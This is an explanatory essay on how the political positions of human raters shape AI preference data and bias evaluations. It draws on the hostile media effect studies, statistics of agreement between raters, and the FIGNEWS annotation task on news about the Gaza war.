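# Partisan raters and the meaning of "balanced" in AI preference data and evaluations

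## Raters, their positions and four meanings of "balanced"

An AI developer cannot define a good answer to every question in advance, so it pays people, called raters, to judge answers and uses their judgments to train and test its models. Some fields call raters annotators, labelers or coders, and a model can also do the job. Raters pick the better of two answers, flag dangerous ones and, on political subjects, mark whether an answer is balanced. The people who know an ongoing conflict best are often residents, emigrants or officials of a government with a stake in it, and the verdict matters to them personally.

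In an invented case, countries A and B are fighting over a border town that A's army holds. A shell hits the town's hospital, and someone asks a chatbot who fired it. The chatbot answers that outside investigators traced the fragments to A's artillery, and that A's government denies this and blames B. Three raters grade the answer. A woman who lives in the town marks it "balanced". Her cousin, who emigrated ten years ago, marks it "biased towards A", because half of it reports a denial that the cousin considers a lie. An employee of A's information ministry marks it "biased against A".

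### Where the marks go

Marks like these reach a model by several routes. The best known is preference data. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer uses many such choices from many raters to train the model towards the kind of answer they pick. Developers often do this with a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' choices. Raters also write safety labels, which sort requests and answers into harmful and acceptable. Once a model exists, raters grade it in evaluations, the tests that a developer or customer uses to decide whether it is good enough. Anthropic lists such work in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that accompanies the model's release. ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues clauses from companies' documents, reproduces a passage from the card saying that Anthropic engages workers through data platforms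 for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave.

Somebody then has to turn several opinions into one label. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, describe the usual methods: a majority vote, an average, or a ruling by an "expert" adjudicator. A majority vote fails in the hospital case because the three raters gave three different marks. Two of the marks favoured opposite sides and the third was in the middle, so the average is "balanced", but the rater who chose the middle mark (discussed below) did not mean "balanced" by it. An adjudicator would settle the matter, but the label would then depend on who the adjudicator is. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a study of data annotation, argues on these grounds that designers manufacture "ground truth", the set of labels that a project treats as correct,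 starting when they choose whom to recruit.

The choice can affect how answers are graded even when the original raters never see them. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had experts mark AI answers about the news as neutral or not, then tuned an automated judge to reproduce those marks. On about 160 answers new to the judge, it scored 0.86 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The judge can now grade any number of answers without an expert, and it would reproduce any leaning that the experts shared.

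### Positionality

The resident, the cousin and the official differ in positionality, the way a rater's social and political place shapes what the rater notices and how the rater judges it. The idea comes from feminist standpoint theory, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, emerged in the 1970s from Marxist feminism and feminist critical theory in several social sciences. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, traces it further back, to Hegel's account of what a master and a slave can each know about the relation between them. Her best illustration comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who argues that women's work in caring for bodies and houses frees some men for abstract work. The better the women do this work, the less it looks like work to those men, who come to regard it as natural. The men aren't lying, since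 their daily activity gives them no occasion to notice the work.

Haraway (1988) supplied the vocabulary in *Situated Knowledges*. She attacked what she called the "god trick", the pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere". She argued instead that all knowledge is situated, meaning that everyone sees from somewhere, and that others can hold an observer to account only if the observer admits where. In the same essay she rejected relativism, the idea that all views are equally good, though people often read her as endorsing it. In her view, it mirrors the god trick because it too denies that location makes a difference. She also denied that being oppressed is enough to make people see truly, writing that the standpoints of the oppressed "are not 'innocent' positions" and need the same critical examination as any other.

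Harding calls for "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to examine themselves and their community as critically as their subject matter. She recommends starting from the lives of marginalised people because this raises questions that people in comfortable positions don't think to ask. She says these lives supply the problems but not the solutions, and that outsiders can learn to ask the same questions, as Hegel did about slavery without being a slave.

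Standpoint theory gives a good reason to ask the woman in the border town what the chatbot's answer leaves out, because she may know which batteries stood on which hill, or that the hospital had already lost its power. It doesn't justify treating her rating as correct by definition. The theory is also harder to apply to a war than to a household or a factory, since it needs some agreement about who has more power. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, observe that the two sides of a real conflict often dispute this. In the hospital case, both governments would claim to be the victim.

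Arzberger and colleagues found evidence that positionality influences AI annotation, but not in a consistent way. They asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a skincare product, highlight the passages that mattered, and say which part of their own identity had shaped their reading. One Black woman tagged her gender for the job advertisement and her ethnicity for the skincare one. A line about "flawless fairness" made one woman feel good, while another took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. Recording only the workers' gender or nationality would have captured little of this. The study cannot show how far identity changed anyone's rating, because it had no comparison group and its instructions told the workers to look for such an influence.

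### Parties, partisans and people with no stake

A party to the conflict is a rater whose own group, state or safety is at stake in it, and a partisan is a rater who favours one side. A rater is often both, but a student on another continent who has never seen the town and hangs B's flag in the window is only a partisan, and a shopkeeper in the town who curses both armies is only a party. The resident, the cousin and the official are all parties, but their positions differ. The resident is an in-country rater, the cousin is a diaspora rater, and the official is a state-aligned rater, meaning someone employed or directed by a government with a stake in the conflict.

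An uninvolved rater has no declared side and no personal stake. Such raters usually also lack knowledge of the conflict, which is a reason not to treat their ratings as a neutral standard for measuring the others. They may not realise that the town has two names and that using either one implies a claim to it. Mediators face the same trade-off. Stray and colleagues cite research on "insider-partial" mediators, who can sometimes resolve a conflict despite their close ties to it.

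A mark on a form does not show why the rater made it, and a party's mark may differ from other people's for at least three quite different reasons.

The cousin sincerely sees an aggressor's excuse taking up half of the answer. Psychologists call the general pattern the hostile media effect, in which opposed partisans tend to see the same coverage as biased against their own side.

The official's mark may be strategic misreporting. Even an official who privately thinks the answer is fair has reason to mark it down, because a model that learns from enough such marks will learn to leave the investigators out. The resident marks the answer "balanced" out of fear. She agrees with her cousin, but A's soldiers search phones at the checkpoint on the road out of town, and nobody will ask her about that mark.

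These reasons call for different remedies, and hiring more raters of the same kind helps with none of them. A designer can handle sincere perception by recruiting from both sides and keeping their marks separate. Misreporting requires checks, such as test items whose right answer is already known. Frightened raters need anonymity that they have grounds to believe in. Fear pushes marks towards whatever the local authority would like, which makes them agree with one another, so the most frightened town can produce the most consistent data. The reasons also mix in practice, since an official can believe every word of the ministry's line and still exaggerate it.

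Even mild exposure changes what raters are willing to write. The study by Arzberger and colleagues concerned advertisements for a secretary and a skin cream, where the worst outcome for crowd workers was embarrassment. In follow-up interviews with five of them, one woman said she had been uncomfortable sharing personal details until she felt sure that Prolific, the recruitment platform, would not pass them on. A man said that sitting alone at a computer made disclosure easier. Other workers in the study gave one-word or irrelevant explanations, which the researchers read as "strategic withdrawal", a choice not to invest more effort or emotion. That reading is plausible, but a worker in a hurry would have given the same explanations.

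### Four meanings of "balanced"

Even if all three raters were candid, they could still disagree, because "balanced" has at least four meanings in AI testing, and a form that doesn't define the word leaves each rater to pick one. Stray and colleagues complain that AI companies' neutrality tests do not rigorously define "balance", "bias" or "neutral" either. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls true political neutrality impossible, partly because what seems neutral to one person may seem biased to another and partly because a moderate opinion is itself a political position. It then offers eight techniques for approximating neutrality, but anyone using them still has to decide what to approximate, and any of the four meanings could be the target.

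The most mechanical meaning is equal treatment of mirrored requests. A tester asks the chatbot to argue that side A fired the shell, then that side B did, and checks whether it helps as willingly and as well both times. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 11 models, in 16 languages and on 14 social and political topics. A judge model graded 12,318 pairs of passages, one for and one against, and found 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics. When three judge models from different developers graded the same pairs, the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. The three agreed on which topics were most uneven and on the direction of the lean. The ranking of topics therefore seems reliable, but the overall percentage depends a good deal on the choice of judge.

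The researchers also asked each model for neutral passages and measured where these fell between the model's own case for and case against. This neutral point moved with the language of the prompt. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12%. Systematic variation was only 12% of the total, however. The rest came from the wording of individual prompts, so a single answer is weak evidence of where a model stands. If the resident types in B's language and the official in A's, they may be grading answers with different neutral points from the same chatbot.

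A test of mirrored requests is indifferent to the facts. A chatbot that writes two equally fluent briefs, one for each culprit, passes it.

"Balanced" can also mean that each side approves equally. Stray and colleagues define neutrality this way and call it maximum equal approval. A neutral answer is the one that opposed sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. They defend the definition by its purpose, which is to keep the trust of people who disagree. They apply the test only to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and not to questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The test therefore doesn't cover who fired a shell, which is a question of fact even when people feel strongly about it.

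A third meaning is weight in proportion to the evidence. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit in which language models graded encyclopedia articles, takes its definition from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Under that definition, a neutral article presents significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally, does not exaggerate fringe views and does not state seriously contested assertions as facts. The standards that Goldfarb and colleagues developed with their experts also treat giving equal weight to a strongly supported claim and one with little evidence as a failure. Most journalists would recognise this meaning, but it is hard to apply when A's government loudly contests the investigators' finding. If a denial is enough to make an assertion "seriously contested", any government can secure half of the answer by issuing one. If it is not enough, a rater who has a position of their own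 must decide whether the denial is serious.

The last meaning is a match to a population's views. Researchers test this by comparing a model's answers to survey questions with the public's. OpinionQA, as Amayuelas and colleagues describe it, compares a model's opinions with those of 60 American demographic groups. Stray and colleagues object that nobody has argued that the distribution of public opinion is neutral. The hospital example illustrates their objection. Suppose A has 30 million people, four fifths of whom blame B, and B has 10 million, nine tenths of whom blame A, while everyone else blames their own country. Then 25 million people blame B and 15 million blame A, so a matching answer gives five eighths of its weight to the version that the shell fragments contradict. If researchers polled only B's citizens, a matching answer would instead give nine tenths of its weight to the version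 that blames A.

The table compares three possible answers on each meaning of "balanced" that a single answer can satisfy or fail. The approval entries are guesses about how the two publics would react.

| Answer to "Who shelled the hospital?" | Equal approval | Weight of evidence | Match to both populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each government blames the other. | Comes closest: neither side loves it or hates it | Fails: omits the fragments | Fails: implies an even split |
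| Fragments point to A's artillery; A denies it. | Fails: B's public likes it far better | Passes | Fails: most people believe the reverse |
| Most people in the two countries blame B; a large minority blame A. | Fails: A's public likes it better | Fails: omits the fragments | Passes |

Mirrored requests have no column because they concern pairs of answers. A chatbot could give any of these three answers and still write equally good briefs for both sides. Each unhappy rater can appeal to a reasonable meaning of "balanced". The official can correctly say that most people in the region reject what the chatbot said, and the cousin can reply that a bare denial got more room than the evidence for it deserves.

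### What agreement between raters measures

Projects that collect labels usually report reliability, which is how far their raters agree. Validity is whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure. Labels can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy every morning.

Raw agreement flatters raters, because two people marking at random will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

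kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and less than 0 when they agree less often than that. Suppose two raters each read 100 posts about the war, each calls 50 of them biased, and they agree on 80 (40 that both call biased and 40 that both call unbiased). By chance alone, both would call 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the posts biased and another 0.25 unbiased, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In a real project, two people who rated English passages for Amayuelas and colleagues also reached a kappa of 0.60.

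On heated subjects, the chance correction can lower kappa even when raters agree just as often. Suppose the same two raters are angrier and each calls 90 of the 100 posts biased, but they still agree on 80. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11.

This form of kappa requires two raters who have both labelled every item. Large projects rarely have that, so many report Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters, allows missing labels and can count small disagreements on a graded scale as less serious than total ones. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Goldfarb and colleagues set a minimum alpha of 0.67. Their two experts reached 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.83) and 0.65 on which way the non-neutral answers leaned.

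Neither statistic can detect a bias that the raters share. Suppose both readers of the 100 posts work for A's ministry and call a post biased whenever it criticises A's army. If half of the posts do, the two readers agree on every post and kappa is 1, but their "biased" label only marks which posts criticise A's army. Suppose the emigrant cousin then replaces one of them, and also calls half of the posts biased but agrees with the remaining official on only 30 of the 100. Kappa drops to −0.4. By the usual standard the project has got much worse, but the change of rater has only revealed a disagreement that already existed.

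Harding pointed out that when different observers repeat a scientific experiment, the values on which they differ show up as differences in their results, but scientific method has no procedure for finding the values they all share. Goldfarb and colleagues similarly concede that their experts' consensus is not objective truth, and that a different panel with equal qualifications might have produced different labels. They recruit across American party lines to reduce this risk, and their analysis of political lean so far covers only the American left and right. A panel recruited this way could split evenly on taxes and still hold a single view of who shelled a hospital. A designer who responds to a low kappa by dropping the raters who disagree most will unintentionally create such a panel.

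## Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers of the same newscasts

In the invented case, the cousin and the official read the same answer and found it biased in opposite directions. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) documented this pattern among real viewers and gave the hostile media effect its name. The result was puzzling at the time because partisans usually find mixed evidence encouraging, so they should have found mixed news coverage encouraging too. Lord, Ross and Lepper had earlier shown supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same pair of inconclusive studies. Each camp accepted the findings it liked, criticized the others and came away more convinced.

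The effect did not always appear. Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% of them thought the media had been fair. Of those who saw a bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate specific articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people still cared about the campaign, so the researchers looked for a subject that people felt more strongly about.

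### Thirty-six minutes of news about Beirut

In September 1982, after the Israeli army had moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Chatila. Much of the American news coverage dealt with how far Israel was responsible. Over the next six weeks the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students from introductory psychology classes and from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. On a questionnaire, 68 students called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 called themselves generally pro-Arab, and 49 reported mixed or neutral feelings. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%.

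All the viewers watched the same six segments from NBC, ABC and CBS, 36 minutes in total, mostly in small groups that mixed the three camps. They then answered questions about the segments.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Focus on Israel's role (1 = too much, 9 = not enough) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
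| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The figures for references are percentages that the students estimated after the tape ended, not counts. The researchers had no objective measure of the coverage to compare with these estimates, and they left careful content analysis to others. The pro-Arab and pro-Israeli estimates can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was more accurate.

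### What a guideline can and cannot correct

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. In the first, different standards, viewers agree on what a programme contained but judge it against different beliefs about what happened. If a programme divides the blame evenly, a viewer who is sure that Israel was mainly responsible thinks it is too lenient on Israel, and a viewer who is sure of the opposite thinks it is unfair to Israel. In the second, different perception, viewers disagree about what the programme contained, as they did over the share of favourable references.

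The researchers compared the bias ratings of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students while statistically controlling for what each student believed the programmes had contained. The gap between the groups remained large, so they differed in the standards they applied as well as in what they perceived.

A written guideline can prevent much of the disagreement that comes from raters using different standards. If the form in the hospital case defined "balanced" as giving weight in proportion to the evidence, the cousin and the official would at least be answering the same question, though they could still disagree about the evidence. To prevent that, the guideline would have to state whose findings count, and its author would be deciding the dispute before any rater saw the answer.

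Differences in perception are harder to correct with instructions, because a rater who remembers mostly hostile references already believes that the rating is fair. Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004) tested three explanations on 87 supporters and 63 opponents of genetically modified food. Partisans might remember the hostile parts best, apply different standards of relevance, or classify the same passage as favourable to the other side. Only the difference in classification appeared to explain the hostile media effect. If that also holds for coverage of wars, raters need worked examples, such as a government's denial marked as neutral, more than they need a definition of fairness. Vallone and colleagues doubted that labelling fully explained the results of their own study, because both sides expected neutral viewers to turn against them, though partisans would surely prefer to believe that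 neutral viewers would come round to their view.

How people are asked about bias also affects how much they report. Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, had 102 Americans read a *New York Times* report of a knife attack on Israelis. Half first answered eight questions about specific features, such as the headline, wording and omissions, with the article in front of them. The other half first rated its bias overall, without the article. On a scale from 0 to 10, perceived bias averaged 3.13 for the features and 4.56 overall. People who gave the overall rating first then rated the features as more biased (3.9) than people who started with the features did (3.13). Rating the features first did not significantly lower the overall rating.

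A designer could reasonably conclude that raters should have the text in front of them and answer specific questions before any general one. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of those two changes, and raters finding less bias is an improvement only if the article was fair, which was Litovsky's own judgment.

### Knowledge pushed the two sides further apart

In the Beirut study, partisans who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. The correlation was 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students. The researchers relied on these self-ratings because disputes over the facts made their 16-question factual quiz hard to score. Self-rated knowledge correlated strongly with emotional involvement (0.74), so the two are hard to separate, but knowledge was consistently the better predictor of perceived bias.

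Vallone and colleagues suggest that people who know more about a conflict find more discrepancies in the coverage because they have more to compare it with. Developers hire knowledgeable raters for this ability. But if the pattern holds, a developer who screens for knowledge of a conflict and recruits from both sides should expect the two sides' ratings to diverge and kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, to fall.

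### How large the effect is, and where it fails

Later studies mostly found the effect, but at a smaller size. *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a preregistered meta-analysis written as a master's thesis, reports that Hansen and Kim's 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies found an average correlation of 0.296. That corresponds to a gap between the two sides of about 0.6 standard deviations. Krismer criticises their statistics and their mixing of experiments with surveys in which people rated the news in general. Krismer used only studies where both sides rated the same material and found a similar gap of 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93), based on 46 results from 23 studies.

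The Beirut study had the largest gap, 2.24. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap that size means that when one partisan is drawn at random from each side, there is about a 94% chance that each will see the coverage as kinder to the other's side than the other does. With a gap of 0.67 the chance is about 68%, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Krismer also found smaller effects in more recent studies, though the Beirut study probably accounts for some of that trend, because every other study in the analysis dates from 2001 or later. In five of the 46 results, partisans saw the coverage as kinder to their own side than their opponents did, and one of those results was clear.

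People with a stake in a conflict appear more likely to see balanced coverage as biased against them than people who merely sympathise with one side. Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002), in *Hostile Media Perceptions*, studied the 1997 strike at the delivery company UPS before the union's members had voted on the settlement. They wrote a news article that gave both sides equal room and sent it to managers and to members of the Teamsters union. On scales from −5 to 5, the 84 managers thought it favoured the union (1.2) and the 51 union members thought it was biased against the union (−1.1). Students who sympathised with one side thought the article slightly favoured that side, though these differences were not statistically significant. In the terms used here, the managers and union members were parties to the conflict and the students were only partisans. Christen and colleagues suggest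 that belonging to an organisation in the dispute may produce the effect, and they note that the Beirut study also recruited from partisan associations.

Raters also respond to what they think they are reading. In the experiments on genetically modified food in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (Gunther and Schmitt, 2004), as Litovsky describes them, partisans saw a hostile slant in a text presented as a news article, but found the same text neutral or even favourable when it was presented as a student's composition. A likely reason is that partisans worry about a wide audience. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, but raters who know that their rating will help train a model with millions of users may treat the answer more like a news article. These experiments do not show whether they do.

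The effect has persisted in research on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Matthes, Schmuck and von Sikorski, 2023) found that supporters of each side saw a balanced series of photographs as biased towards the other side, whether or not the series supposedly had a large audience. Litovsky's result was weaker and one-sided. People who blamed Israel more saw more bias against Palestinians, but those who blamed Palestinians more did not see more bias against Israel. Her sample contained only 37 declared partisans, most of whom did not feel strongly about the conflict.

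### When Democrats and Republicans agreed

The best evidence that partisans can rate political text alike comes from *Fair and Balanced?* (Budak, Goel and Rao, 2016). For the study, 749 paid American crowd workers rated 10,502 political articles that 15 US outlets published in 2013. Two workers rated each article, and only one of them saw the outlet's name. The ratings did not correlate with the workers' party affiliation, and the two workers agreed 81% of the time.

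That percentage needs the chance correction from the previous section, because most of the articles were rated neutral. In the *New York Times*, about 70% of the descriptive articles were rated neutral, 20% left-leaning and 10% right-leaning. If both workers' ratings were distributed this way, chance alone would produce 54% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.59. That is respectable, but no better than the 0.60 between the two people who rated passages for Amayuelas and colleagues. In a preliminary check, agreement was in line with earlier studies even among articles that did lean.

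The workers had an easier question than the Stanford students because they didn't have to decide whether an article was fair. Budak and colleagues asked them whether it was positive, neutral or negative towards members of the Democratic Party, and separately towards members of the Republican Party. An article about a Democrat's bribe is negative towards Democrats, and a Democrat can mark it that way without conceding that the newspaper was biased. This leaves little room for raters to apply different standards. In the hospital case, the cousin and the official could probably agree that the chatbot's answer is negative towards A's army.

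Wording can't fully explain why the crowd workers agreed and the students in the Beirut study didn't. The students also answered a question about tone when they estimated the share of favourable references to Israel, and they disagreed badly. They were working from memory after half an hour of footage of a massacre, and many belonged to campaign groups. The crowd workers had the text before them, read mostly routine stories and had passed a test of political knowledge. They had party preferences, but few can have had a personal stake in an article about healthcare or the budget. American partisans do find some news hostile. Kaufhold (2024) showed 1,332 Americans partisan outlets and partisan content, and they regarded the other side's content as hostile but not the outlets. The Beirut and crowd-work studies differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from them which difference produced the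 agreement.

Budak and colleagues chose the easier question to avoid measuring bias against an objective truth, which they thought might be impossible. They concede that the facts may favour one party on some issues, so coverage that is equally positive about both may misinform. A developer who asks only about tone will get labels that both sides accept, but won't be able to tell from them whether the facts justified an answer's tone.

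### The argument for using only uninvolved raters

There is a serious case for hiring raters who belong to neither side. At least one side in the Beirut study misjudged the share of favourable references, and uninvolved raters lack the loyalty that may have caused the mistake. They also gain nothing by lying and have no reason to fear soldiers. But using only uninvolved raters assumes that they have no side, that they know enough, and that their midpoint is the truth. The 49 neutral students allow a test of each assumption.

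On every measure, the average response of students who called themselves neutral was closer to that of the pro-Israeli students than to that of the pro-Arab students. The neutral and pro-Israeli students did not differ statistically significantly in their judgements of the share of favourable and unfavourable references, the effect on neutral viewers or the editors' views. Vallone and colleagues warn against reading this as support for the pro-Israeli complaint. They note that American opinion had generally favoured Israel, so the neutral students may have been more pro-Israeli than they realised. Decades later, Litovsky also found that some people who called themselves neutral leaned to one side. Of the roughly 65 in her study, 10 put more of the blame on Israel and 12 on the Palestinians.

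The neutral students in the UPS study rated the article as neutral, but this is weaker evidence for the assumption than it seems. Christen and colleagues had already tested the article on 20 students from the same university and taken the neutral ones' view of it as a sign that it was balanced, so the later result mainly confirms that two groups of students on one campus agreed.

The neutral students' verdicts varied with how much they knew about the conflict. Only those who knew relatively little shared the pro-Israeli students' view that the newscasts were biased against Israel. Those who knew about as much as a typical partisan gave ratings midway between the two sides. The subgroups were small, about 25 students each, and the students had rated their own knowledge. Even so, two panels of equally "neutral" raters would have labelled the same newscasts differently because one knew more.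 A developer could look for uninvolved raters who know the subject well, but few people study a war closely without forming a view of it. Training newcomers wouldn't solve this, because whoever chose their reading could shape their views.

The weakest assumption is that the midpoint is the truth. Several numbers could serve as the midpoint. The point halfway between the two partisan averages is 4.8, which is almost exactly "fair". The neutral students averaged 3.8. All 144 students together averaged about 3.9, largely because the pro-Israeli students outnumbered the pro-Arab students by more than two to one. A project that used 4.8 would label the newscasts fair, and a project that used either of the other numbers would label them somewhat biased against Israel. Partisans can also move the point halfway between their averages by changing their ratings. If the pro-Arab students had averaged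 8.7 instead of 6.7, it would have risen to 5.8, on the pro-Israeli side of fair, even though the newscasts were the same.

A text that takes a middle position can still be inaccurate. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025), a paper on annotating news at scale, treats presenting plainly unequal views even-handedly as a bias in itself, and a hard one to spot because it is "actively masquerading as neutrality". The chatbot answer in which each government simply blames the other is an example.

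Vallone and colleagues hoped that careful content analysis might show which side was right about the coverage. Content analyses of the Gaza war have so far reached opposite conclusions about the *New York Times*. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025), an analysis of more than 14,000 articles from the war's first year, found that the *Times*, the BBC and CNN were much more likely to portray Israeli victims as identifiable people than Palestinian victims. The Media Line's *Study Finds New York Times Coverage Skews Against Israel in War Reporting* describes an analysis in which Edieal Pinker concluded that the *Times*'s coverage created sympathy for the Palestinian side. By Pinker's count, the *Times* mentioned Israel over three times as often as Hamas and seldom reported that Israeli operations had killed Hamas fighters. Both sets of counts may be correct, since the analysts counted different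 things, and choosing what to count already involves a view of what fair coverage would contain.

Neutral raters therefore also judge from a position, shaped by ignorance or default sympathies. A neutral student at Stanford in 1982 had grown up with one country's news, and a viewer who knows little about a subject can check the newsreader's account against little else. Nobody thinks to ask these raters where they stand, but Haraway's objection to "seeing everything from nowhere" applies to them as much as to partisans.

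Uninvolved raters are still worth including because they can show how an answer strikes people who know little about the conflict, as many of a chatbot's users will. A developer should ask these raters what they know and whom they blame, and keep their ratings separate from those of partisans. The developer should also recruit them in more than one country, since students in Cairo who called themselves neutral might have rated the same newscasts on the other side of the midpoint of 5.

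## Sixteen teams label news posts about the Gaza war

FIGNEWS, a 2024 project, collected labels for news about the war in Gaza while the war was still going on. The labels were meant for training and testing software, whereas the psychologists behind the Beirut study wanted to measure how partisans disagree. FIGNEWS was a shared task, a common format in computational linguistics in which organisers give many teams the same data and problem. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024) reports what sixteen teams did with the project's bias task.

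The organisers gathered public Facebook posts containing the word "Gaza" that verified accounts published between 7 October 2023 and the end of January 2024. They kept 3,000 posts each in Arabic, English, French, Hebrew and Hindi, choosing those that drew the most reactions around ten key moments of the war. They hid the account names and dates and added machine translations into English and Arabic. Raters gave each of the 15,000 posts one of seven labels: unbiased, biased against Palestine, biased against Israel, biased against both, biased against others, unclear, or not applicable.

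Every team had to label at least the first two batches of posts, and every team wrote its own labeling guidelines. FIGNEWS documents a lot of disagreement, but because the raters differed in both background and instructions, it is poorly suited to showing what caused that disagreement.

### Organisers and raters

Six of the eight organisers worked in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt or the West Bank, and two in the United States. A Qatari research fund paid part of the cost. The call for participation, FIGNEWS's *Framing the Israel War on Gaza* (2024), invited teams to study the "bias and double standards prevalent in news articles", so raters were told that bias was common before they started labelling.

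Of the 85 raters, who described themselves on a voluntary form, 43 were native speakers of Arabic and 21 of Urdu. The rest included a few native speakers of Italian, Persian and Dutch. The most common regions of origin were South Asia (24), the Levant (19) and North Africa (16). Nobody listed Hebrew as a native language, though one rater declined to answer, and there is no sign of an Israeli team. An Israeli could still have taken part, because the form had a question about region but none about citizenship. An Arab citizen of Israel would probably have answered "Arabic" and "Levant".

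If there were no Israeli raters, all the raters who were party to the conflict came from one side. FIGNEWS therefore can't test for the hostile media effect, in which each side sees the same coverage as slanted against it. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that some groups were heavily over-represented and that teams may have signed up because of views they already held.

### What the labels left open

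The seven labels mention Israel and Palestine but not Hamas, so each team had to decide whether hostility to Hamas is bias against Palestine. One French post accuses Hamas of hiding among civilians and adds, "Our war is against Hamas, not against the people of Gaza." In the organisers' tally, 88% of the teams labelled it biased against Palestine. An Israeli rater might object that the post distinguishes Hamas from Gazans, and a Palestinian rater might reply that it blames Hamas for deaths caused by Israeli bombs. A separate label for bias against Hamas would have let both raters record their readings of the post.

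The organisers' examples also pointed raters toward particular labels. Their sample of an unbiased text describes Israeli operations as a response to rocket attacks from Gaza, an account of who started the fighting that many Palestinians would dispute. In a second task, six teams marked the posts as propaganda or not, and the only sample of propaganda was a boast about "our troops" defeating a threat from Gaza. The more teams labelled a post biased against Palestine, the more teams tended to call it propaganda (a correlation of 0.74). For bias against Israel, the correlation was −0.07. The posts themselves may explain this difference, since many evidently came from the Israeli side, but teams that took their idea of propaganda from the sample would have produced the same pattern.

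The teams' guidelines were quite different. Bourahouat and Amer (2024) had their team look for bias in grammar, including passive verbs and verbs turned into nouns. Under their rules, an invented headline such as "Hospital hit in Gaza" is suspect because it omits who hit the hospital. In *BiasGanda at FIGNEWS 2024 Shared Task*, Blqees, Al Wardi and colleagues (2024) compiled a codebook of terms and concluded that most of the posts were biased against Palestine.

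Given all this, the low agreement between teams is unsurprising. The organisers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, and multiplied it by 100. Kappa averaged 44.5 between members of the same team and 21.9 between members of different teams. Two raters from the same team chose the same label 63% of the time, compared with 39% for two raters from different teams. The comparison is slightly uneven because the organisers measured agreement within teams on posts set aside for that purpose, and agreement between teams on the 1,800 other posts in the first two batches.

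### Ten law students at Birzeit University

The Sina team consisted of ten master's students of law at Birzeit University in the West Bank. In this report's terms, they were in-country raters and parties to the conflict. *Sina at FigNews 2024* (Duaibes, Jaber and colleagues, 2024) describes their work. Mustafa Jarrar, one of the FIGNEWS organisers, co-wrote the paper.

The organisers calculated a kappa of 61.4 within the Sina team, the third highest of the sixteen, and 11.8 between Sina and other teams, the second lowest. The team's paper gives an average kappa of 0.808 for bias, but the twenty values in that column average about 0.63. The averages for kappa and F1, another measure of agreement, seem to have been swapped.

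Each of those twenty values measures agreement between two students on 60 posts that both had labelled. Two pairs agreed perfectly, and one pair agreed slightly less than expected by chance (−0.11), although all ten students shared a university, a profession, a training course and a side in the war.

It would be natural to expect a Palestinian team to find more bias against Palestine than other teams did. It found slightly less.

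| Label | All sixteen teams | Sina |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| Biased against Palestine | 29.2% | 27.0% |
| Biased against Israel | 10.9% | 2.6% |
| Biased against others | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Biased against both | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Unclear | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| Not applicable | 2.8% | 1.1% |

Sina labelled 2,916 of 10,800 posts biased against Palestine and 285 biased against Israel, a ratio of about ten to one. For all teams together, the ratio was under three to one. Sina's students called a smaller share of posts biased in any direction than the teams did overall, and the difference was proportionally much larger for bias against Israel.

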